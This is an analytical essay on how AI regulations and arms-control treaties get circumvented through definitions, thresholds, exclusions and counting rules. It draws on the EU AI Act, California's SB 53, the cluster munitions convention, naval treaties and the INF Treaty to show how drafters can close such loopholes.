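# Circumventing AI prohibitions: how definitions are exploited and how to write rules that hold

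## What circumventing an AI prohibition means

Circumventing a prohibition means complying with its wording while still doing what its drafters wanted to stop. Governments and companies now prohibit some AI systems and uses, and the people who write these rules face a problem long familiar to arms negotiators and tax legislators. A rule has to describe what it forbids, and anyone who wants the forbidden thing can look for a version that the description doesn't cover.

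Suppose a country bans training any AI model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, because its legislators believe that a model trained on that scale could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A company called Northgate had planned a training run of three times the limit. It stops the run at 0.99 × 10²⁷ operations.

Whether Northgate has circumvented the law depends on what it does next. If it gives up the larger model and sells the smaller one, it has changed its behaviour just as the legislators hoped. But it could pass the unfinished model to a sister company, which trains it for another 0.99 × 10²⁷ operations and hands it to a third company, which does the same. The law's limit applies to each company separately, so all three have stayed under it, yet the last one holds the model that the legislators feared. This is circumvention, conduct that satisfies the words of a rule while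 defeating its purpose. If Northgate instead reports 0.99 × 10²⁷ operations and secretly continues training in an undisclosed data centre, it breaks the words of the rule and hides the fact, which is a concealed violation. If it announces that it will finish the run as planned and pay any fine, it commits an open breach.

These call for different remedies. Inspectors, chip inventories and informants can uncover a concealed violation, but they don't help against an open breach, which is already visible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede this about the detection methods in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States. For open breaches, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of the offending project. Circumvention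 evades both kinds of remedy, because an inspector who visits Northgate finds accurate logs and a prosecutor can point to no broken rule. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes a similar distinction for a monitored limit on AI training, between a secret cluster of chips, which is a problem of detection, and a training run shared by several firms or countries, which is a problem of accounting and attribution.

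Lawful change is much harder to separate from circumvention. On the day the chips stop, Northgate's logs look the same whether it has given up or is about to telephone its sister company. The figure of 0.99 doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because a legislature that sets a limit tells everyone how much it allows, and a company that honestly means to comply may well use all of it. The evidence that does distinguish them comes later, from where the model goes and what it can do. By then the model exists and somebody may have copied it.

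Sometimes it is unclear whether a developer has circumvented a rule even when all the facts are known. Suppose that Northgate keeps its smaller model, spends a year on better training methods and reaches the feared capability at 0.99 × 10²⁷ operations, without using a sister company or any other trick. Every developer tries to make training more efficient, whether or not there is a ban. Daley treats such gains as a separate category because they change how much capability a given amount of computation produces. Whether they count as circumvention depends on the purpose of the rule. Northgate has defeated that purpose, whatever it intended, if the legislators wanted to prevent a weapons-capable model from existing, but not if they wanted only to slow the growth of very large projects. If the statute contains a number but no stated purpose, a court has to guess which they wanted. The agreement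 proposed by Scher and colleagues would settle the question by restricting research into training algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

### Models, training and inference

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A computer sets these numbers during training by adjusting them repeatedly, usually using vast amounts of data, to improve the outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

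*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rates one NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, at 990 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would need about 32,000 years to reach Northgate's limit, and 100,000 chips would need just under four months. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Work on this scale requires buildings, power and a great many people, which is much of why compute appeals to people drafting a limit. As Daley argues, a large run is a fairly visible industrial event, and it can leave evidence before the model is complete.

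Developers first train a model at length to give it general abilities. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually for much less time, to adapt it to a task or a manner of answering. Developers can also produce a capable model through distillation, in which they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities with far less computation than the teacher needed. Inference is the use of a trained model, during which its parameters do not change.

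Each of these complicates a ban on training. Someone has to decide whether fine-tuning counts towards the same total as the original run. A student model may fall well under a limit that its teacher exceeded. A training ban does not cover inference, but Daley points out that reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, can gain new capabilities at that stage without a new training run.

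### The elements of a prohibition

A drafter makes at least seven decisions when writing a prohibition, and a party that wants to circumvent it can exploit any of them.

| Element | What it settles | How a party can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Which people, companies or states owe the duty | A company outside the group does the work, and a company inside it buys the result. |
| What is defined | Which systems, capabilities or uses the ban covers | A developer redesigns or relabels a product until one word of the definition no longer fits. |
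| The number (threshold) | The amount above which the ban applies | A developer stops just below it and makes up the difference by means that the ban does not measure. |
| The counting rule | What goes into the total, and when a new total starts | Partners divide one project into pieces that nobody adds together. |
| The exceptions | Who may do the forbidden thing, or for what purpose | A developer files commercial work under research or defence. |
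| The territory | Where the conduct has to occur | A company carries out the prohibited step in a country without the ban and brings the product home. |
| Who interprets | Who decides what the words mean in a doubtful case | A party that judges its own conduct adopts the reading that permits what it already wants to do. |

The European Union's AI Act, a broad law adopted in 2024, is uneven on these points, but its territorial reach is wide. According to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act covers companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are established, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Moving a head office abroad therefore does little to help a company avoid the Act.

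The definitions leave more room. Article 5 of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, forbids systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. A vendor that adds another kind of evidence can argue that the ban no longer covers its product. The ban on building facial recognition databases covers only "untargeted" scraping of images, so a vendor can argue that its scraping has a target. Either argument may fail, and the qualifying words serve a purpose. Without "solely", the ban could reach ordinary police work in which a suspect's history is one piece of evidence among several. But a word added to protect legitimate conduct also helps others argue that the ban doesn't apply to them.

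Much then depends on who interprets the prohibition. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. A company unsure whether its product is prohibited can therefore get official guidance, but only a court can give it a final answer.

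### Existing prohibitions at the end of 2026

People who work on AI policy often speak of red lines, meaning prohibitions on an AI system, capability or use that should hold whatever the benefits of crossing them. Few red lines have the force of law. Article 5 is the best-known set. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned eight practices:

- manipulation or deception that causes significant harm
- the exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation to similar effect
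- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- crime prediction from profiling alone
- facial recognition databases built by untargeted scraping
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places

Several of these bans include exceptions in the same sentence. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

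In 2026, the EU added two more bans, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

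The newer bans are worded to make relabelling harder. Had the EU banned only systems whose intended purpose is to undress people, the maker of such an app could have called it a photo editor. The operative text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also forbids a company to market a system whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) go further and expect the provider to allow for users who find ways round those safeguards. A new label no longer helps the app's maker, though it can still argue about what is "reasonable" and which modifications are "significant". The dispute is then about the system's design, which a regulator can at least test,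 rather than the maker's stated purpose.

Legislators have also put compute thresholds into law, but these trigger duties rather than bans. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider owes additional duties for what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and that a provider above it can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

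California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The requirements for developers above the threshold include published safety frameworks, transparency reports and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A developer that stays just below the threshold avoids paperwork and scrutiny, whereas Northgate avoided a ban, but it has the same incentive and means to keep the count down. The legislature knew that the threshold would miss some dangers, and acknowledged in its findings, included in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models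 from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

AI companies have also drawn red lines for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe capabilities that call for further precautions. Each company writes and interprets the rules that bind it, and can revise them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, an account of a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, includes a proposal that regulators measure whether companies keep these commitments.

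Contracts are the other private source of prohibitions. Developers' terms of service rule out certain uses and commonly forbid customers to train competing models on a model's outputs, which amounts to a private ban on distillation. A contract ordinarily binds only its parties, so those terms may not bind an outsider who obtains the outputs from a customer. Participants in the London meeting wanted governments to write red lines into their own purchasing contracts, which they thought could happen sooner than a treaty.

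### Proposed prohibitions

International red lines for AI in general remain proposals. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which The Future Society helped to launch around the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits. The London meeting built on that call and discussed possible red lines in seven areas, from manipulation to military escalation, but did not reach full consensus on any list. Its participants expected governments and companies to try to circumvent limits by citing national security and by presenting superficial human oversight as sufficient. They also recognized that it would be hard to verify whether a person who approves a machine's decision has reviewed it. A person who approves a decision without reviewing it can still satisfy the wording of a rule that requires human approval.

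MIRI's draft agreement goes much further than the Global Call. States would agree not to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by any means. They would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's presumption begins, and place large clusters of AI chips under international monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist, and the annotated draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes its numbers as best guesses. The agreement also explicitly forbids one way of circumventing it, which is to break up a cluster of chips, or reassign the chips, so that they no longer meet the treaty's definition of a cluster.

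## Exclusions negotiated into a definition

A ban's definition determines what people may keep as well as what they must give up. An exclusion is wording, usually added at someone's request, that leaves an object outside the definition. It goes further than an exception for a stated actor or purpose, because the excluded object is not legally the forbidden thing and its owner needs no permission.

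The history of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, shows how negotiators arrive at such words. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. The bomblets fall across a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people decades later. Article 2(2) covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Subparagraph (c) then leaves out a munition that meets five conditions:

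- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it has not exploded as intended.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down.

A weapon that fails any one of these remains a cluster munition, however well it does on the other four.

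### The weapons that stayed legal

The conditions describe sensor-fuzed weapons, which armies mostly use against tanks. A typical artillery shell of this kind releases two submunitions above the target area. Each spins as it descends on a parachute or small wings, while its sensors scan the ground. If the sensors detect something that matches a stored profile of an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug at it; otherwise, it should destroy itself. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, applied the definition to five such weapons.

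| Weapon | Explosive submunitions | Weight of each | Under the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 shell (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Legal |
| BONUS shell (France and Sweden) | 2 | 6.5 kg | Legal |
| SADARM shell (United States) | 2 | 13.6 kg | Legal |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | Banned |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D bomb (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Banned |

Number and weight decided every case, because Jenzen-Jones credited all five weapons with target detection, self-destruction and self-deactivation, though self-deactivation was unconfirmed for the Russian bomb.

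Some of the results look odd. The Convention bans the American bomb, although it was the most precisely delivered of the five. It bans the Russian submunition when a bomb carries fifteen of them, but not when a rocket carries five. The American bomb holds ten canisters with four warheads in each. Jenzen-Jones thinks a canister dropped by itself would probably be legal if its warheads were about 600 grams heavier. Critics whom Jenzen-Jones cites call the limits on number and weight largely arbitrary, because neither can be shown to prevent indiscriminate effects or make duds less dangerous.

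I would not dismiss the weight limit so quickly.

The four-kilogram minimum stops a manufacturer from exempting an ordinary bomblet by fitting it with a better fuse. France's OGRE shell held 63 submunitions of 244 grams each, according to *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie's (2009) history of the negotiations. A new fuse would still leave each of them far below the minimum.

Subparagraph (c) also states why an excluded munition must have the five characteristics, which is "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". A lawyer could cite that purpose against a weapon that has all five characteristics and still scatters duds across a village. Canada's implementing statute, as Justice Canada publishes it, repeats the five characteristics but omits the purpose, so a Canadian court would have to look for it in the Convention.

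### Who asked for the exclusion

The process began in February 2007, when 46 governments meeting in Oslo undertook to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording left room to argue that a particular weapon caused no such harm, and the organisers dropped it from the draft for a conference in Vienna that December. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) recounts that the new draft covered cluster munitions as a category and left three spaces for exclusions. Delegates used two of them to exclude munitions that release no explosive submunitions, such as flares and smoke. Anyone who wanted to keep a weapon with explosive submunitions now had to argue for excluding it in the third.

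France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain were especially active in a group that wanted to keep some of these weapons. A larger and looser group, which the organisers called the "teetotallers", wanted to leave the last space empty. Costa Rica, Indonesia and Lebanon were prominent in it.

Countries that owned cluster munitions proposed excluding submunitions that destroyed themselves or met a set reliability rate. Several of these countries owned the M85, a self-destructing bomblet whose performance in southern Lebanon, where Israel fired it in 2006, undermined both proposals. Researchers from Norway and Britain tested the claim that the M85 worked 99% of the time against what they found on the ground there. According to Landmine Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009), a report by campaigners, their study disproved the claim.

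In Dublin, the New Zealand ambassador Don MacKay ran the talks on the definition. He made delegations defend their proposals in open meetings, with the Red Cross and campaigners in the room, and often asked an independent bomb-disposal expert for a technical opinion. Borrie writes that many participants knew most of the proposed criteria were really meant to exempt weapons that delegations already had in their stockpiles.

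Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist, proposed the weight limit to simplify the definition and close loopholes. Borrie reports that French military advisers heard Dullum present the idea and realised it might save APACHE, their runway-attack weapon. France and Norway also wanted to keep BONUS. But campaigners supported a weight limit too, so a proposal isn't necessarily bad because it suits a country's arsenal.

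### Britain's nine bomblets

Britain tried to keep a weapon by defining cluster munitions to exclude it. Its Apache helicopters could fire the CRV-7, a rocket that released nine M73 bomblets. Amnesty International UK's *Agencies accuse UK government of reclassifying cluster bomb* reported that the government listed the rocket as a cluster munition in November 2006 and said in July 2007 that it no longer was one. Shortly before the Dublin conference, The Herald's *The great British bomb scandal* reported that the Ministry of Defence had by July 2007 adopted a definition that required at least ten bomblets per rocket. One Apache carried 76 rockets, enough to release 684 bomblets in a single volley.

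The ministry also defended its position on substance, telling The Herald that it supported a ban on cluster munitions that cause a problem after a conflict, and that some types do not. But American forces had used the M73 in Iraq in 2003, and Human Rights Watch had reported unexploded bomblets there. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*, the Foreign Office made a similar case for the M85, telling a parliamentary committee that the British version fell outside the government's definition of a "dumb" cluster munition because it had a self-destruct mechanism.

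The British rocket meets the Convention's limit, which is also ten, but it is still banned because its bomblets do not search for a target. If the drafters had joined the five conditions with "or", Britain could have kept the CRV-7 on its bomblet count alone, and any state could have kept an ordinary cluster bomb by adding an electronic fuse. On 28 May 2008, near the end of the talks, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all the cluster bombs it had in service.

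### Landmines and white phosphorus

Negotiators had dealt with a similar problem in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. A protocol agreed the year before defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The word "primarily" let a government argue that a mine a person could set off had some other main purpose, so the treaty dropped the word.

The treaty explicitly excludes some mines. A mine designed for vehicles does not count as an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device, which sets it off when someone tampers with it. The definition of such a device refers to intentional disturbance, but a person on foot can accidentally set off some vehicle mines by disturbing a tripwire or tilt rod. Campaigners argue that the treaty bans these mines whatever their makers call them. Some governments answer that it does not apply to vehicle mines.

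The United States protected some of its anti-tank mines by packing anti-personnel mines in with them. It asked the negotiators for a broader exclusion that would let it keep these mixed systems. They refused, and it did not sign the treaty.

The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons restricts weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. It excludes munitions with "incidental incendiary effects", such as smoke and illuminating shells. White phosphorus ignites in air and produces thick smoke, but it also burns through flesh. Because the definition depends on a weapon's primary design purpose, a white phosphorus shell designed to produce smoke can fall outside the protocol even when soldiers fire it to burn people.

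American forces used white phosphorus against insurgents in Fallujah in 2004, and Israel fired it over Gaza in 2008 and 2009. Neither country was bound by the protocol at the time, so neither was circumventing it, but these uses led campaigners to call for a definition based on what a weapon does. The smoke exclusion protects a real military use. In June 2009 the British minister Bob Ainsworth told Parliament that British forces had used white phosphorus to screen troops, in an answer reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. The same shell can screen troops or burn people, so its design does not show which use a gunner intends.

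### Whether exclusions are worth their price

Opponents say exclusions leave a ban with little effect, because states keep the weapons they value and give up only those they no longer want. Defenders reply that without exclusions, the states that own the weapons would not sign. Events after Dublin partly support both arguments.

Britain finished destroying its stockpile of 190,828 cluster munitions and 38.7 million submunitions in December 2013, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom*. That total overstates the treaty's effect. Article 36, a British campaign group, points out that the armed forces had already scheduled a significant number of the munitions for destruction and had never considered them suitable for use. France withdrew the OGRE shell when it signed, but its officials had already reviewed the French stockpile and concluded that most of it was of limited use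 and that BONUS could fill part of the gap.

Several states have bought the excluded weapons. By 2020 Finland, France, Norway, Sweden and the United States all held BONUS, and Germany had planned a new production run of SMArt 155 for 2024, Jenzen-Jones reports. A BONUS round cost $25,000 to $35,000 and a SMArt round $50,000 to $60,000, according to an American memo of 2002. These purchases don't amount to a return of the old cluster bomb, because an army that pays so much for two submunitions has little reason to saturate a landscape with them. The remaining danger is that some will fail, as sensor-fuzed submunitions have in Iraq and Syria. Campaigners therefore insist that states holding these weapons prove that the weapons don't behave like cluster munitions, according to Landmine Monitor.

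The effect on signatures is harder to measure. According to Cluster Munition Monitor (2010), 108 states signed, 94 of them at the opening ceremony in December 2008. The exclusion probably helped bring in France and Germany, which had both worried that the ban would cover their sensor-fuzed weapons. It did not bring in the United States, Russia or China. Britain signed after losing both of the weapons it had fought to keep, but it had also sought and won an exemption for sensor-fuzed shells. The United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty because it was refused an exclusion, yet 122 states signed that treaty when it opened.

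On this evidence, the narrow exclusion in the Convention was worth accepting. It exempted a weapon that works differently from the one that had caused the harm, and its conditions kept the ban on the cheap bomblets that made up most stockpiles. The broader exclusions that Britain and others wanted would have exempted those bomblets too.

### Emotion recognition in the EU AI Act

Legislators made similar bargains over the EU AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education. The final Act bans it only in workplaces and education, and exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons.

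The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving. The ban itself refers only to inferring emotions, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the definition's biometric limit to it as well. This leaves a large gap. The ban stops an employer from using software to infer anger from a worker's voice, but not from the wording of the worker's emails. The guidelines do count typing patterns as biometric data.

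The Act's recitals also exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition, so that a system can warn a tired pilot or driver. A vendor whose camera scores office workers for boredom might relabel the result as fatigue and keep the same hardware and much of the same software.

The medical and safety exclusion can be exploited in the same way, and the Commission has tried to prevent this. Its guidelines confine "safety" to the protection of life and health, so a shop cannot use the exclusion to monitor its staff's emotions to prevent theft. Under the guidelines, the exclusion also does not cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems meant to detect burnout or depression there. These readings are sensible, but they do not bind a court. The exclusion in the Act still depends on what a system is intended for, which makes it closer to the incendiary-weapons protocol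 than to a measurable limit such as four kilograms.

### Live and later facial recognition

The Act's ban on facial recognition and similar identification by police covers only "real-time" use, with exceptions for certain searches, threats and serious crimes. The Act classes identification after the event as high-risk instead and sets conditions such as authorisation by a judge or an independent authority. Parliament had wanted to ban live identification without exceptions and to allow later identification only for serious crimes, with a judge's approval.

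A police force could try to escape the ban by recording a crowd, searching the faces five minutes later and claiming that the identification was not live. To prevent this, the Act's definition of "real-time" includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention" and excludes identification only after a significant delay. The Act does not set a number of minutes, but the Commission's guidelines suggest that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. That test fits the purpose of the ban, since police who identify people while they are still present can stop or follow them.

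A hard case soon arose in Hungary, where parliament in March 2025 made it easier to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition against people who commit minor offences, including attending a banned assembly. Civil-liberties groups argued that police could submit images and receive matches while a march was still going on, which would make the system "real-time" in substance even if officers sent the images one at a time. Under the Commission's test, whether the system counts as real-time depends on how fast the matches come back. A technician can measure that speed, but it is much harder to establish the intentions behind an emotion-recognition product.

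### Questions to put to a proposed exclusion

- Which existing product would it protect, and who owns that product? Britain's limit of ten looked like a general principle until somebody counted the bomblets in its rocket.
- Can an inspector test the condition on the object itself? Weight, number and delay can be measured. A "primary" purpose usually has to be taken from the maker or the user.
- Does an object have to meet all the conditions, or will one do?
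- What is the cheapest change that would bring the feared object inside the exclusion? For the American canister it was about 600 grams per warhead. For an emotion-recognition system it may be a new label.
- Does the evidence of safety come from real use? The M85 did well in the claims made for it and badly in Lebanon.
- Who would refuse to join without the exclusion, and would the ban still be worth having if they stayed out?

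## Numerical limits and how things are counted

A numerical limit gives lawyers less to argue about than a phrase such as "primarily designed", but somebody still has to decide how to measure the thing being limited. A warship can weigh thousands of tons more when it leaves port than when it returns, and a rocket flies farther with a lighter warhead. An agreement that limits ships by weight or missiles by range therefore needs a counting rule, which settles what to measure, in what condition, and what to add together. Designers work to the rule as well as to the number, so they have a reason to use more of anything the rule leaves out.

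### Weighing a warship

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in battleship building. The text, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each, most aircraft carriers to 27,000 and other warships to 10,000. It also capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and carriers.

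The negotiators had to agree on how to measure a ship's weight. The obvious method was to weigh it with a fixed fraction of its fuel and supplies aboard, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog. The American delegates objected that their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than an Italian ship built for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, each extra ton of oil would leave an American ship with a ton less for guns or armour. The compromise, called standard displacement, counted the ship with its crew, ammunition, food and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water, although no ship ever went to sea in that condition.

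The gap between the two measures could be large. The Naval Historical Center describes an American carrier design of 1922 that displaced 38,830 tons in normal condition and 33,000 under the treaty definition. The carriers built from it, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, could hold 6,688 tons of oil. About 1,300 tons of that had to stay in the tanks to balance the guns and superstructure on the other side of the ship. The treaty did not count this oil towards the limit, though it would have counted lead ballast used for the same purpose.

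Ships already in service kept their old national ratings, so a fleet's total tonnage mixed two measures. In 1929 the British MP Cyril Cobb asked whether the navy would re-rate its older ships for comparison with other fleets, since the new method would considerably reduce their recorded tonnage (Hansard (1929)).

The treaty let each country convert two battleships or battlecruisers, which it would otherwise have had to scrap, into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The American designers expected theirs, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, to reach nearly 36,000 tons. Halving the engine power would have reduced the weight but made the ships about seven knots slower, and the navy refused. Instead, it used a clause that allowed up to 3,000 tons of added protection against air and submarine attack when rebuilding "retained" ships, and applied the allowance to ships it was still building.

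The American reading had some merit, because both hulls existed before the treaty and turning a battlecruiser into a carrier is a kind of reconstruction. But the clause refers to equipping "existing tonnage", and its drafters apparently had later refits in mind. A carrier that needs the allowance to be finished has no earlier weight to add it to. The other powers did not pursue the matter, and for most of the ships' careers the navy listed them at 33,000 tons "with an asterisk", as Naval Gazing puts it. Together, the two allowances had raised the ordinary carrier limit by a third.

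The Washington Naval Treaty counted only ships of more than 10,000 tons as aircraft carriers, so smaller ones did not count toward a country's carrier tonnage limit. Japan used this gap in 1929, when it laid down *Ryūjō* with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons. The London Naval Treaty closed the gap the following year by defining a carrier by its purpose, "whatever its displacement" (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

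### The range of a ballistic missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a briefing for the US Congress.

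The treaty, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), measured range in two ways. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along a predictable arc, so the negotiators defined its range as the longest distance it had flown in tests. A cruise missile flies like an aeroplane and can turn or come down early, so they defined its range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. An outside observer usually has to estimate that distance from the missile's weight and fuel capacity as well as its flights.

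The ballistic rule relied on an event that satellites and radars could observe, but it gave a developer an easy way to avoid the ban. One test beyond 5,500 km legally made a missile a long-range weapon, however short its later flights. American senators noticed this in 1988, before they approved the treaty, and the chief negotiator, Maynard Glitman, confirmed that a single long test would be enough. The State Department then qualified his answer in a letter, saying that the missile could still fall under the ban if the long flight used a different arrangement of rocket stages or warheads from the later short ones. The department did not say in the letter whether Moscow agreed.

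More than twenty years later, Russia tested the RS-26, a missile on a mobile launcher. *RS-26 Rubezh*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists five flights.

| Date | Distance flown |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | 8 km (failure) |
| May 2012 | 5,800 km |
| October 2012 | 2,000 km |
| June 2013 | 2,000 km |
| March 2015 | 2,000 km |

The successful long flight carried a single light warhead and exceeded the limit by 300 km. The next flight carried a heavier payload. *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro* (Rehbein and Swegle, 2025) questions whether the RS-26 could have flown 5,500 km with several warheads. If it could not, it was close to the case in the State Department's letter.

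Russia had a plausible reason for the short flights. They ended at Sary-Shagan in Kazakhstan, where Russia tests its missile-defence radars and had previously sent older long-range missiles to study how to get past missile defences. The United States never charged that the RS-26 broke the INF Treaty. Outside the INF band, the missile would still have been restricted, because it would have counted against Russia's limits under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia shelved the RS-26 in 2018.

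In November 2024, after the INF Treaty had lapsed, Russia fired an intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said it was based on the RS-26, while Ukrainian intelligence named a different missile, Rehbein and Swegle report. Even if the Pentagon was right, the strike shows what the design could be used for, not what Russia intended in 2012.

### The 9M729 and Russia's counter-charges

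The INF Treaty collapsed over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty allowed Russia to test sea-launched and air-launched missiles of any range from a fixed launcher on land, if the launcher was used only for tests. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and then flown the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as lawful by itself, but according to the US, Russia used the two together to develop a mobile ground-launched missile of a banned range.

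This would be a concealed violation rather than circumvention, because the cruise-missile rule depended on how far the missile could fly, not how far it flew from a particular launcher. Splitting the tests made the breach harder to detect. The tests began in 2008, but the United States did not raise them with Russia until 2013. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the government had learned only late in the series that the missile was ground-launched.

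Russia denied the charge. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that the missile had flown to its maximum range in September 2017 and covered less than 480 km. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and attributed its extra length to a larger warhead and guidance system. American officials did not attend, arguing that seeing the canister could not establish how far the missile flew. A single short flight cannot establish this either, as the Congressional Research Service's account of cruise-missile testing shows. But the United States kept most of its evidence secret, so outsiders could not verify much of the charge.

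Russia made three counter-charges. One was that the rockets the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests were themselves banned missiles. The United States cited the treaty's permission for research boosters. Another was that armed drones were banned cruise missiles. The treaty's wording supported this charge, since it defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up mainly by aerodynamic lift. The United States answered that a drone lands and flies again, which is a sensible distinction but not one in the treaty's definition.

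The third charge concerned the Mk-41 launcher at an American missile-defence site in Romania. The Mk-41 fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships, and Russia argued that it could also fire them from land. The United States replied that the Romanian version lacked the necessary software and equipment. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States fired a Tomahawk from an Mk-41 on the ground in California. The test showed that Russia's worry had a technical basis, but it did not prove an earlier breach, because the treaty classified a launcher by the missiles it had held or fired.

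### Export missiles just below the limit

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 as a political understanding among exporting countries, not a treaty. Its members apply a strong presumption against exporting any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 km. A second tier places looser restrictions on systems that can carry a smaller payload that far.

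Manufacturers soon made missiles to fit under the limits. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile at 280 km and 480 kg. India and Russia gave their jointly built BrahMos cruise missile a range of 290 km, which kept it out of both tiers. After India joined the regime in 2016, the partners tested a version with a range of about 450 km.

A missile can fly farther with a lighter payload, so a seller can keep the stated range under a limit by quoting it for a heavier one. China offered its M-11 missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 800 kg, but with 500 kg aboard it would fly more than 300 km. The United States imposed sanctions over transfers of M-11 technology to Pakistan, and in 1994 China accepted that missiles should be judged by their "inherent" capability. The regime's own rules also tell governments to take the trade-off between range and payload into account,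 so regulators have to calculate what a missile could do with a lighter load instead of relying on the seller's figures.

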